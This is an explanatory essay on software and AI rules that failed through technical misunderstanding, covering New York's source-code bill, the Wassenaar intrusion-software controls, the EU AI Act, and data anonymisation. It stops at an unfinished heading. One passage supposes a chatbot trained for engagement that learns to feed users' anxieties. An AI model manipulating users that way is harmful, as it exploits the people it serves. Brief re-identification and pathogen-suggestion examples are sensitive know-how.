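# AI and software rules that failed because they misunderstood the technology

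## How a rule can misunderstand the technology it governs

In August 2017 a member of the New York City Council proposed that city agencies publish the source code of the automated systems they use to make decisions about residents. The Council dropped that requirement before passing the bill in December, and set up a task force to study the subject instead.

Governments have written rules for software since at least the 1970s, first for databases of personal records and later for encryption, online tracking, credit and hiring decisions, and artificial intelligence. Every such rule depends on assumptions about how the technology works. Its drafters may assume, for instance, that source code shows why a program refused someone a benefit, or that a person who clicks "accept" on a website has made a choice about tracking. If an assumption is false, the rule can fail even when its aim is reasonable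 and people try to comply. Other failures only appear to come from such misunderstandings, because a company that dislikes a rule benefits from calling its drafters ignorant. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of both the technology and how rules fail.

### Programs that people write and programs that training produces

Courts in many parts of the United States use a scoring rule, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), to help judges decide whether to release a person before trial. One of its scores estimates whether the person will come back to court. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that supports courts in using the rule, this score takes four facts about the person, adds up points for them and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6, on which lower is better. The points themselves appear in NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the American association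 of criminal defence lawyers. The whole calculation fits in fewer than ten lines:

```
points = 0
if pending_charge:                      points = points + 1
if any_prior_conviction:                points = points + 1
if missed_hearings_last_2_years == 1:   points = points + 2
if missed_hearings_last_2_years >= 2:   points = points + 4
if missed_hearing_before_that:          points = points + 1
score = scale[points]    # a fixed table: 0 to 7 points become 1 to 6
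```

A defence lawyer can check this score by hand. A client with a pending charge and one missed hearing last year has 3 points, and would have 2 without the pending charge. The lawyer cannot tell from the rule alone whether a missed hearing deserves two points, because that depends on what happened in real cases. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures built the rule from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. But each number is tied to a named fact, and there are few enough numbers to argue about one at a time.

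A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, called weights, rather than from instructions that a person wrote. For example, *microgpt* (2026), a file of about 200 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a very small language model on a list of people's names. The model has 4,192 weights. Of these, 432 represent the 27 symbols (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name), 256 represent the positions in a name, 3,072 are in the layer that does most of the computation, and 432 turn the result into a score for each symbol.

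The program first sets every weight to a small random number. It then takes one name, predicts each letter from the letters before it, and measures its error as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the letter that came next. It uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves all 4,192 weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this 1,000 times with successive names. Before training, the model gives almost equal probability to each of the 27 symbols, so the error is close to log 27, or about 3.3, and the output is gibberish. After training, it prints new names that resemble the ones on the list.

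The code is the same before and after training. Readers who commented on Karpathy's file reported adapting the design to other data. One got melodies and another got little stories in emoji, still with about 4,000 weights. So an outsider who read the published code would learn how training proceeds but almost nothing about what the finished model will do. Publishing the weights as well would let the outsider run the model, but no single weight corresponds to anything like "missed a hearing last year". Commercial models are the same kind of object but far larger. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of weights in models such as GPT-4 in the trillions. Someone who wants to know how such a model treats people mostly has to test it much as one would test a drug, by running it on many inputs and recording the results.

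### Rules that nobody can obey and rules that do not help

Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, ask whether the people governed by a proposed AI rule can comply with it and, if they do, whether the rule is reasonably likely to reduce the harm without imposing too great a burden.

Whether people can comply with a rule depends partly on technical feasibility, meaning whether agreed engineering methods exist that can do what the rule demands. In some cases the method may not exist. Watermarking hides a statistical mark in AI-written text for a detector to find, but Guha and colleagues wrote in 2024 that whether this can be done reliably was heavily disputed. In other cases many methods exist, but experts disagree about which of them meets the goal. Computer scientists have many definitions of "fairness", for example, and these cannot all hold at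 once. A method may also work only by giving up something else that the law protects. A presidential order required American federal agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial groups equally, but under the Privacy Act of 1974 they collect as little personal data as they can, and 21 of 25 agencies reported data problems that got in the way of the assessment.

Mismatch is a different defect. Here people can obey the rule, but their obedience does not reduce the harm it targets. Guha and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results drawn from personal data. It has an exact definition. A procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

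P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Differential privacy guarantees that results look much the same whether or not any one person is in the data, and two numbers, ε and δ, limit how much they can differ. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including a person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent. If ε is 10 instead, the probability can rise by a factor of up to about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. A company could use either setting and still satisfy a law that said only "use differential privacy".

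Judging whether a rule fits a technology also means asking what people could do without that technology. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour to students without scientific training. Guha and colleagues replied that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers, and that inspecting the laboratories willing to make dangerous strains might do more good than restricting language models. Their reasoning is sound, but it compared Wikipedia with the chatbots of 2023. A regulator would have to repeat the comparison for the far more capable models of 2026, and could reach a different conclusion.

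The two defects need different fixes. When no method exists, a drafter can wait, fund research or demand something else. A mismatch requires a different policy, which may have nothing to do with AI. For example, Guha and colleagues observe that anyone worried about the emissions from training models has strong reasons to prefer a general carbon tax to a tax on AI computing.

### Three outcomes

Rules with these defects end in one of three ways. Sponsors withdraw or rewrite some while they are still proposals, as happened in New York. This failure costs the least because nobody has yet spent money on complying, and it often leaves good evidence in successive drafts and hearing transcripts.

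Some rules that misunderstand a technology are impossible to obey. For example, a statute might require developers to mark every AI-written paragraph so that a detector would always recognise it. Developers could not comply as long as no such mark existed. The regulator may then leave the law unenforced, firms may withdraw a product, or both sides may accept paperwork that only resembles compliance.

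Other laws take effect and people obey them, but the harm continues as before. Cookie banners, which ask website visitors to consent to tracking, are the familiar example. This kind of failure is hard for regulators to see because compliance figures can look excellent, so someone has to measure the harm itself. A law that is impossible to follow can also become an ineffective one when a regulator accepts the paperwork and stops asking for what the paperwork describes.

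### When to blame misunderstanding

None of these outcomes proves that the drafters misunderstood anything. A technical misunderstanding here means a false assumption about the technology without which the rule would have been written differently. It caused the rule's failure if drafters with the same aims, opponents and budget, but an accurate understanding of the technology, would have written a different rule that worked better. If they would have written the same rule, or if their different rule would also have failed, the failure had another cause.

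Nobody can observe the imaginary drafters, so the test's result is a matter of judgement. The closest thing to direct evidence is what the real drafters did after someone corrected them. If they kept their text word for word, they probably had other reasons for it. A rewrite is evidence that the assumption mattered, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because whoever corrected them may have had an interest in changing the rule.

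Of the other reasons a rule can fail, lobbying is the hardest to separate from misunderstanding. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Witnesses from industry told the senators that AI would bring enormous benefits and that nobody could stop it. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not think a pause in AI development would happen. Leach points out that the same industry described the technology as both unstoppable and too fragile for strict rules. The study presents representative quotations and does not count how often each claim came up. It documents the argument and how it was received, but not its effect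 on any bill. A claim that serves the industry's interests can also be true. Once a company has published a model's weights, for example, nobody can recall the copies.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short brief of the work by Guha and colleagues, traces the problem to unequal access to information. A few private companies know the most about the risks, and legislators depend on them for expertise. Lobbying can then spoil a rule by giving its drafters a false belief, in which case misunderstanding is the immediate cause of the failure and lobbying is the underlying one. If the drafters understand what they are conceding, the failure does not count as a misunderstanding under the test, though they may be at fault in other ways.

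A sound rule can still fail if it is weakly enforced. Guha and colleagues treat this as a matter of institutional feasibility, meaning whether the government has the staff and skill to run a scheme. In 2022 fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs went into public service. Guha and colleagues also quote a federal advisory committee on a Justice Department programme for civil rights in the age of AI, which listed one attorney and had asked for 24 full-time staff. Comparing places with the same rule but different enforcement can help identify this cause. An accounting study they cite found that the benefits of a common financial reporting standard were concentrated in countries that tightened enforcement at the same time. Stricter enforcement would probably not have helped if the standard had rested on a technical mistake. A study of hedge funds, by contrast, found that disclosure brought benefits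 without any enforcement where the readers were sophisticated investors.

A change in politics can end a rule regardless of its technical merits. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some developers to report on their models, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The revocation doesn't show whether the reporting rules were based on a correct understanding of the technology. Guha and colleagues deliberately leave politics out of their analysis, but they acknowledge that an odd-looking rule may be the best version its supporters could get adopted, so clumsy wording is weak evidence that the drafters misunderstood the technology.

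Finally, a legislature may pass a technology-forcing rule, which knowingly requires something that does not yet exist in order to get it built, as American law did with car emissions in the 1970s. If the technology does not arrive in time, the drafters made a wrong forecast, but they did not mistakenly believe that the method already existed. The text usually gives some sign of whether they knew it did not, such as a distant deadline or a procedure for extending it.

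A more sweeping view is that legislators can never know enough. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies to AI the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem", the idea that the facts a central planner needs are scattered among people who cannot easily pass them on. In this view, regulating self-driving cars well would require lawmakers to know the technology and also how each community treats traffic norms, how much risk people accept, and what the local roads and weather are like. The difficulty is real, but much of it is ignorance of circumstances rather than a false belief about how the technology works. The same objection would apply equally to speed limits. It seems a better argument for correctable rules than for no rules.

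### Five tests for a rule

Five questions, put to a draft before it becomes law, are aimed at the assumptions that most easily go wrong:

1. Can people identify the object the rule covers?
2. Does the duty fall on whoever controls that object?
3. Can an outsider check compliance?
4. Does the rule survive people who try to avoid it?
5. Can the authorities revise it?

Identifying AI is difficult because laws define it differently. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) recounts that South Korea and Kazakhstan define it by its ability to imitate human thinking, while the European Union and the United States emphasize autonomy and the production of predictions and decisions. The court score makes a prediction but does little to imitate human thinking, so it might count as AI under the second definition but not the first.

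It matters who controls a system because the company that builds it is often not the one that uses it. New York City makes employers responsible for auditing the hiring software they use, even when an outside vendor wrote it. Critics say the vendor is better placed to find and fix faults.

Marino and Lane (2026) note in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that verifying a claim about training data without seeing the data remains an open problem. They add that modern systems change so often that a system may have changed by the time assessors finish examining it. Their point about speed is plausible, but the paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiment to test it.

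Whether people can avoid a rule depends on what substitutes are available. Guha and colleagues warn that restricting large open models, whose weights anyone can download, may push determined wrongdoers to smaller or proprietary models.

Developers often update their models, sometimes to close a security hole, and a regulator has to decide which updates require a new audit or registration. If every update does, security holes stay open until the audit or registration is finished.

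## Deciding what the rule covers

Drafters usually define what a rule covers by some feature of the technology, such as what a program does, what its maker sells it for, or which details a data file leaves out. The definition fails if the feature does not exist, or if harmful and harmless things share it.

### Hacking tools defined by what the code does

The Arab Spring uprisings revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software bought from Western companies. Britain and France responded in 2013 by negotiating an addition to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 41 countries agree on lists of goods that need a licence for export (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The Arrangement isn't legally binding, so each member has to write the lists into its own law.

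The addition concerned "intrusion software", which a program had to meet two conditions to count as. It had to be "specially designed or modified" to escape monitoring tools such as antivirus products, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine. It also had to extract or alter data, or carry out "the modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the machine would run instructions from outside. The negotiators controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled, apparently so that malware researchers could keep exchanging samples.

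In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research…* (2014), Bratus, Capelis and colleagues replied that engineers change execution paths every day. When a program asks to open a file, antivirus software may divert the request to a check of its own and then let the program carry on. Microsoft built its Detours library to make such diversions, and companies use it to patch, monitor and debug software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in the same way. The negotiators had exempted debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors (programs that run virtual computers), but a short list of exempt products could not cover all the ways engineers combine these techniques.

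This argument barely addresses the first condition, which is a weakness because nobody made Detours to defeat a protection. The argument is stronger for research on exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. Defenders have little use for an exploit that current protections already stop, so the ones they study and build tools around nearly always meet both conditions.

A year later Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, traced the mistake to the word "standard". The negotiators wanted a definition that did not depend on anyone's intentions, but nothing in a program's code marks one path as standard. The standard path can only be the one the programmers intended, and no general method can recover their intentions from the code. If one existed, Bratus pointed out, finding vulnerabilities would be simple and nobody would need the control.

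In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that issues export licences, published a draft rule titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It would have required a licence to export the covered items anywhere except Canada. These expressly included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker. The bureau conceded that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked the public whether it would harm legitimate research.

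The draft rule drew almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences, because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws by email, in bug trackers and face to face. They asked that nobody ever need a licence to report a bug to the company that can fix it. Google had an interest in a narrower rule, but some critics did not. Privacy International, which had pressed Britain to restrict spyware sales, also found in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the draft lacked strong protections for research.

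The United States dropped the draft and went back to the other members. They refused narrower language in 2016 but accepted three changes in December 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes these changes. The controls on products now covered "command and control" of intrusion software, the controls on technology no longer covered people disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks, and a note excluded products that only deliver software updates. The new American rule allowed most exports without an individual licence, unless the buyer was of a listed type or the exporter had reason to know that someone would use the item on a computer without its owner's authorisation. *Information Security Controls* (2022) reports twelve comments on the rule and postpones its start to March 2022. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Updates License Exceptions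 Related to Cybersecurity Items* records a final adjustment that May.

The definition did not cause all of this. The American draft had also withdrawn the usual exemption for mass-market software, and the European Union had put the Wassenaar entry on its own list without waiting for the amendments. But the negotiators changed their text after people explained the technology to them, which is fair evidence that a false assumption had shaped it. They kept the definition of intrusion software and made the controls depend on who receives a tool and what they will do with it, which is the inquiry into intent that they had hoped to avoid. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) found ambiguity in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously, so better wording alone might not have been enough.

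The same question now arises for AI models. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Egan (2026) discusses these controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A model that can find flaws in software is useful both for repairing them and for exploiting them, so a list of its abilities would be an even worse guide to its use than a description of Detours is.

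### AI systems sorted by intended purpose

The European Commission took nearly the opposite approach in its AI Act proposal of April 2021. It borrowed from product safety law, which regulates a product according to the use its maker sells it for. The proposal defined a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specified in the instructions, the advertising and the technical documents. If that use appeared on a list that included sorting job applications, scoring credit and controlling borders, the system was high-risk and its provider had many legal duties.

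Classifying software by its intended use works for a program sold to sort job applications, but not for a large language model, whose developer never has to settle on a use. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and customers could have the same model write advertisements, draft code or rank CVs by typing a different request. Under the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, a small firm that used such a model to rank CVs would have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen, while the developer, which had seen the data, would have had no duties.

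Fixing this took about two years. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, proposed an article stating that general-purpose systems did not fall under the Act merely because they were general. In 2022 the French presidency reversed this and applied many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a listed purpose. The Council's position of December 2022 kept that idea but exempted providers that excluded every high-risk use in their instructions, so a provider could change a model's legal status without changing what the model could do.

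In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of what it called foundation models, regardless of how their customers used them. The final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models", which it defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer markets them. Developers must document the model and supply information to the firms that build on it. They have further duties if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act still classifies finished products by purpose, because that approach had worked for them.

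OpenAI also lobbied European officials, telling them in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and the 2021 design suited an industry that wanted duties to fall on its customers. But the Commission probably did not choose that design as a concession. Member states started to revise it within seven months, a year before ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political subject, and both legislative bodies eventually dropped the assumption that every system has a purpose fixed by its maker.

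*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* argues that if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it will necessarily fail. But medicines are not a single chemical class either, and regulators manage by attaching duties to particular products and claims. Similarly, the final Act's broad definition of an AI system has little effect by itself, because the heavy duties depend on narrower categories such as CV sorters or general-purpose models. The objection is much stronger against a law whose duties apply to "AI" as a whole.

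### Wording that credits a system with intent

A definition can cover roughly the right systems and still describe them badly. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) object that the Act describes the system as deploying these techniques like a strategic actor, and that "purposefully" applies the criminal law's idea of a guilty mind to a statistical process. They fear that enforcers will look for the system's intent instead of examining its outputs and who configured it.

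Much of the answer is in the rest of the article. The ban, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, which are all things that people and companies do. It applies when the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which was not written as a reply, explains that the 2021 proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour and that the legislators added "effect" later. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" as describing techniques that are designed to influence people or objectively aim to. An enforcer can apply that test without attributing a mind to the software.

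Lasser-Chere and colleagues also criticise the Act for defining emotion recognition systems by the purpose of "identifying or inferring emotions", even though the Act elsewhere describes the science behind them as doubtful. But a law can ban selling a product for some purpose without assuming that the product works, as bans on fake cures do. Their criticism is stronger where the Act permits such systems, because a regulator might then ask only how accurate they are.

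Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and it learns to feed users' anxieties, though nobody designed it to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban would still apply under the Commission's guidelines unless the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. Someone who read only the word "purposefully" could easily conclude that the ban does not apply. So the critique identifies a real ambiguity, but its argument is conceptual and does not show that any regulator has been misled.

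### Data that names nobody

European data protection law has long exempted anonymous data. The American health privacy rule allows hospitals to share records freely once they remove 18 kinds of identifier. Both exemptions make sense if anonymity is a property of the file that someone can check once and rely on afterwards.

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 20 dollars. She compared it with state employees' hospital records, which had no names but gave each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code, and picked out the records of the governor, William Weld. In 2000 she calculated from census data that the combination of those three facts was likely to be unique for 87 percent of Americans.

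A rough calculation shows why ZIP code, sex and date of birth are enough to single out many people. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and about 80 birth years make some 58,000 combinations. If *n* people live in a ZIP code area and are spread evenly over the combinations, the chance that nobody else there shares yours is about e^(−*n*/58,000). That is 84 percent in an area of 10,000 people and 60 percent in one of 30,000. Some ages are more common than others, which lowers both figures.

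Later studies used richer data. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers with the names removed. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates was enough to single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of 1.5 million mobile phone users.

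Philippe Golle repeated Sweeney's calculation in 2006 and got only 61 percent for the 1990 census and 63 percent for the 2000 one. Daniel Barth-Jones argued in 2012 that the governor had been easy to find because newspapers had covered his collapse at a public event. He also argued that the voter roll left out many adults, so a single match on it did not prove that the governor was the only resident who fitted. Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 re-identification attacks in 2011 and found an average success rate of about 26 percent, but only two of the attacks were on data prepared to a recognised standard. One of those two used health records and identified 2 people out of about 15,000.

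To name a person whose record is unique in a file, an attacker also needs a second source that links the same facts to a name, and has to know that the match is not a coincidence. In 2019, Luc Rocher and colleagues presented a statistical model that estimates how likely a match in an incomplete sample is to be correct. They concluded that 99.98 percent of Americans could be correctly re-identified in any dataset using 15 demographic facts.

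The corrections weaken the claim that anonymisation never works, but they do not justify the exemption as its drafters conceived it. Carefully removing details does protect people, but how much depends on what other information the file's holder can get, which can change after release even if the file stays the same. The EU's current regulation partly allows for this, since its test is which means of identification someone is "reasonably likely" to use. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same coded records can be personal data for one holder and not for another. California went further by letting a company treat data as de-identified only if it takes reasonable precautions, publicly commits not to re-identify anyone and binds recipients by contract. Outsiders can check a public commitment or a contract far more easily than they can confirm that no matching database exists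 anywhere.

### A central term left for later

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Canada's government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, put its main duties on those responsible for a "high-impact system" but left the criteria for such systems to later regulations. In a companion paper of March 2023, the government suggested some factors, such as the severity of possible harm, and expected the regulations to take about two years after the bill passed. Meanwhile, companies could not tell whether their products were covered, and members of Parliament had to debate duties without knowing who would have to meet them.

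In November 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose AI. The bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session for political reasons. It is unclear whether an earlier definition would have brought the bill to a vote in time.

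If a statute leaves a definition blank, the definition can't contain a technical misunderstanding, and the government can fill it in later without passing a new statute. But critics then have nothing specific to correct. Anyone who had used GPT-3 could demonstrate the error in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the member states had a text they could amend. The EU also kept some of the flexibility Canada wanted, since the final Act lists high-risk uses and gives the Commission power to amend the list.

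### Trying a definition on borderline cases

Drafters can find many of these faults by collecting cases and checking whether the definition covers each one. Bratus and colleagues did this for their own alternative to the Wassenaar text. They proposed controlling "exfiltration software", roughly meaning software designed to send out data it did not create without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the computer. They checked this definition against shopping sites that use cookies, targeted advertising, phone apps that ask for the user's location, research on identifying browsers, and employees who expose wrongdoing, and concluded that it would cover none of the five.

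They wanted to spare all five. A definition also has to be tested on things it should catch. A man who knows his wife's passcode might install an app on her phone that copies her messages to him. He is acting as the phone's administrator, and the app tells him clearly what it will send and to whom, so the definition lets it through. If a police officer makes a dissident hand over a phone and its passcode and then installs the same app, the definition may let that through as well, although the control was meant to prevent spying on dissidents. Changing one fact at a time shows that the word "administrator" is at fault and suggests a repair, such as requiring permission from the person whose messages are copied.

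The other definitions in this section would have failed on equally simple cases. The Wassenaar definition would have failed on a researcher who emails a working exploit to the manufacturer in another country, and the 2021 AI Act's definition on a developer who sells a model without stating a use for it. The anonymity exemption would have failed on a hospital file released without names, if someone published a list that matched it a year later.

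It helps to give the cases to people who did not write the text, including an engineer and someone with a reason to escape the rule. If they disagree about a case, either the wording needs work or the drafters have not decided what they want. The drafters can put the agreed answers in the rule or its guidance as examples. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models include such examples. They treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video as signs of generality. A model trained only to transcribe speech can exceed that compute level and produces text, but the guidelines exclude it because it does only one thing.

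## Requiring disclosure of source code

In 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca proposed publishing programs' source code, which seems like the direct way to show how they make decisions. Vacca thought the police precincts in his Bronx district had too few officers. Nobody in the police department could tell him how it worked out the numbers, according to Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model*.

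Vacca's bill, Int. 1696, covered agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people, according to *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*, a summary from NYU's Privacy Research Group. It would have required each agency to publish its system's source code on its website and to let any user "submit data into such system for self-testing" and see the result. The publication requirement assumes that someone can foresee a program's decisions by reading its code. Self-testing only requires running the program and looking at the output, so it works for learned models as well as hand-written rules.

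### The October hearing

The Council's technology committee heard testimony on 16 October 2017. Some witnesses thought published code would not reveal enough, while the city administration, the technology industry and the police warned that it would reveal too much.

The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich supported the bill's aim but raised the main technical objections to it in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before the New York City Council* (2017). She said that the code of a predictive policing program does not show what it will predict, because that depends on its training data. Much of that data is too private to publish, so she proposed that agencies describe how they collected it, state its known biases and release statistical summaries. She also found self-testing inadequate as drafted, because a woman who enters her details and gets a score of 42 doesn't learn the reason for it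 or how she compares with others. An auditor who had access to more data than the public has could check for discrimination. Finally, the bill gave agencies 120 days to comply, while the EU had allowed more than two years for its data protection regulation.

Hidalgo (2017), in *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, also asked for more than code. Speaking for BetaNYC, a group of civic technologists, he requested a public catalogue that listed each algorithm with its purpose, its data sources and a way to test it.

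Opponents of the bill wanted less disclosure. The Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) reports that city officials objected that the bill would endanger security and cover the inner workings of all city software. They added that code was "such a small part of decision-making", which is partly a technical point, since a caseworker may overrule a score. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, called the bill "unworkable" because it could force firms to publish confidential information. Technologists who worked with open-source software replied that publishing code helps people find and fix security flaws.

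The police department feared losing a tactical advantage because criminals with the code could learn where officers would patrol, according to *Testimony on Int. 1696, Relating to the Disclosure of Source Code* (Levinson-Waldman, 2017). Levinson-Waldman's organisation, the Brennan Center, was suing the department for records about its predictive policing. She thought this unlikely, because such programs pick out small areas where officers spend part of a shift and do not track each officer. The department's argument also has the weakness that Stoyanovich had found in the bill, since a forecast depends on crime records that the code does not contain. A burglar might still learn from the code which kinds of record count, so there was some risk.

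### A task force instead

In December 2017 the New York City Council replaced both duties with a task force. The bill, *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), became Local Law 49 of 2018 without the mayor's signature. The task force was to recommend, among other things, how the public could "meaningfully assess" each system and whether agencies could archive the data behind its predictions. But the law did not require anyone to follow the recommendations, or to disclose information that was proprietary or might interfere with police work.

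The mistaken faith in code probably did not defeat the original bill. Stoyanovich had offered the Council a technically better version, with information about data, clearer test results and a longer timetable. The Council instead dropped the self-testing requirement too, although that requirement did not depend on the mistake. Greyerbiehl (2019), in *Automated Decision System Task Force*, attributes the change to the administration's concern that publication would violate its contracts with vendors, and the exemptions in the final law fit that account. The mistake made the bill easier to attack, but the bill would have met the same opposition without it.

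The task force began work in May 2018. Eleven months later, two of its members, Stoyanovich and Barocas, complained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) that the city had not identified a single system for them to study. Officials had cited privacy and security, and offered two examples only the day before the hearing. They had also made the task force abandon its "ADS Cards", a form for collecting specific details about a system from its operators.

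By the time of its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had reviewed four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. It had struggled with the law's definition of an automated decision system, which was broad enough to include a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Members could not agree on a narrower definition, so they recommended that a new central office decide which systems deserved attention first. Agencies might report "descriptions of source code" to this office, but the report did not call for the code itself. Members also disagreed about whether the office should have enforcement powers, and the recommendations did not include them.

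Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told the radio station WNYC that the report could have been written without a task force. City Hall replied, in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019), that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus". Critics outside government published a rival account, *Confronting Black Boxes*, which Richardson (2019) edited for AI Now. The mayor appointed an officer to manage the city's algorithms. Richardson dismissed the appointment in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) as an effort to appear to have done something. Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that the new oversight exempted the police's investigative tools.

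The task force's main handicap was that it could not make agencies tell it which systems they had. A later New York State law, *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 502*, is more modest than Vacca's bill but addresses that gap. It requires government agencies to publish a yearly list of their automated decision-making tools, with a description, start date and summary of the purpose of each. The section expires in July 2028.

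### Why code may be neither sufficient nor necessary

A year before the hearing, a group of computer scientists and lawyers had already made the scholarly case against relying on code. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argued that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair. Their case against sufficiency has six premises:

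1. Experts who read code often miss what it does. Anyone could read the code that contained Heartbleed, a severe security flaw in widely used internet software, and yet it went unnoticed for two years. Commercial tools designed to find that class of error missed it too.
2. A program's behaviour also depends on things outside its code, such as the other software on the machine, the time of day and the data it receives.
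3. The code of a learned model shows only the method of learning.
4. Running the program helps, but testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs.
5. Publication does not prove that the agency used the published program. In a lottery, for example, an operator could rerun an honest program until a friend won, and the result would look like any other.
6. Some systems update themselves after every decision, so any disclosure is out of date at once.

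Kroll and colleagues add a mathematical limit, Rice's theorem, which implies that no checker can decide for every program whether it ever scores men and women differently. Someone could take any program *P* and build a new one, *Q*, that runs *P* on a fixed input and then gives men one score and women another. *Q* treats them differently only if *P* finishes, so such a checker would reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. People can still check particular simple programs. The court-appearance score in the Public Safety Assessment has only 24 possible combinations of answers, so a defence lawyer could try them all.

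Kroll and colleagues argue that cryptography makes disclosing source code unnecessary. Before it knows who will apply, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from its rule. The string does not reveal the rule, but if the agency later changes the rule, the new rule will not match the string. The agency can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that a decision followed from the committed rule, without showing the rule or the applicant's data. This guarantees that the agency applied one rule consistently, though Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may still be a bad one.

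Secrecy can also be useful. If the tax authority published the signs of evasion it looks for, evaders would avoid them. This is a drawback of disclosure, but it does not affect whether code is informative.

The argument succeeds against a law that treats publication as proof of fairness, but it is weaker against a law that uses publication to find faults, because a reader can find one serious fault without understanding the whole program. Kroll and colleagues themselves rank testing with access to the code above testing without it, since testers can use the code to choose which inputs to try. Their cryptographic methods require an agency that is willing to build them in from the start, so they offer little to a defendant who faces an existing program whose owner refuses to discuss it.

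### A hidden function in New York's DNA software

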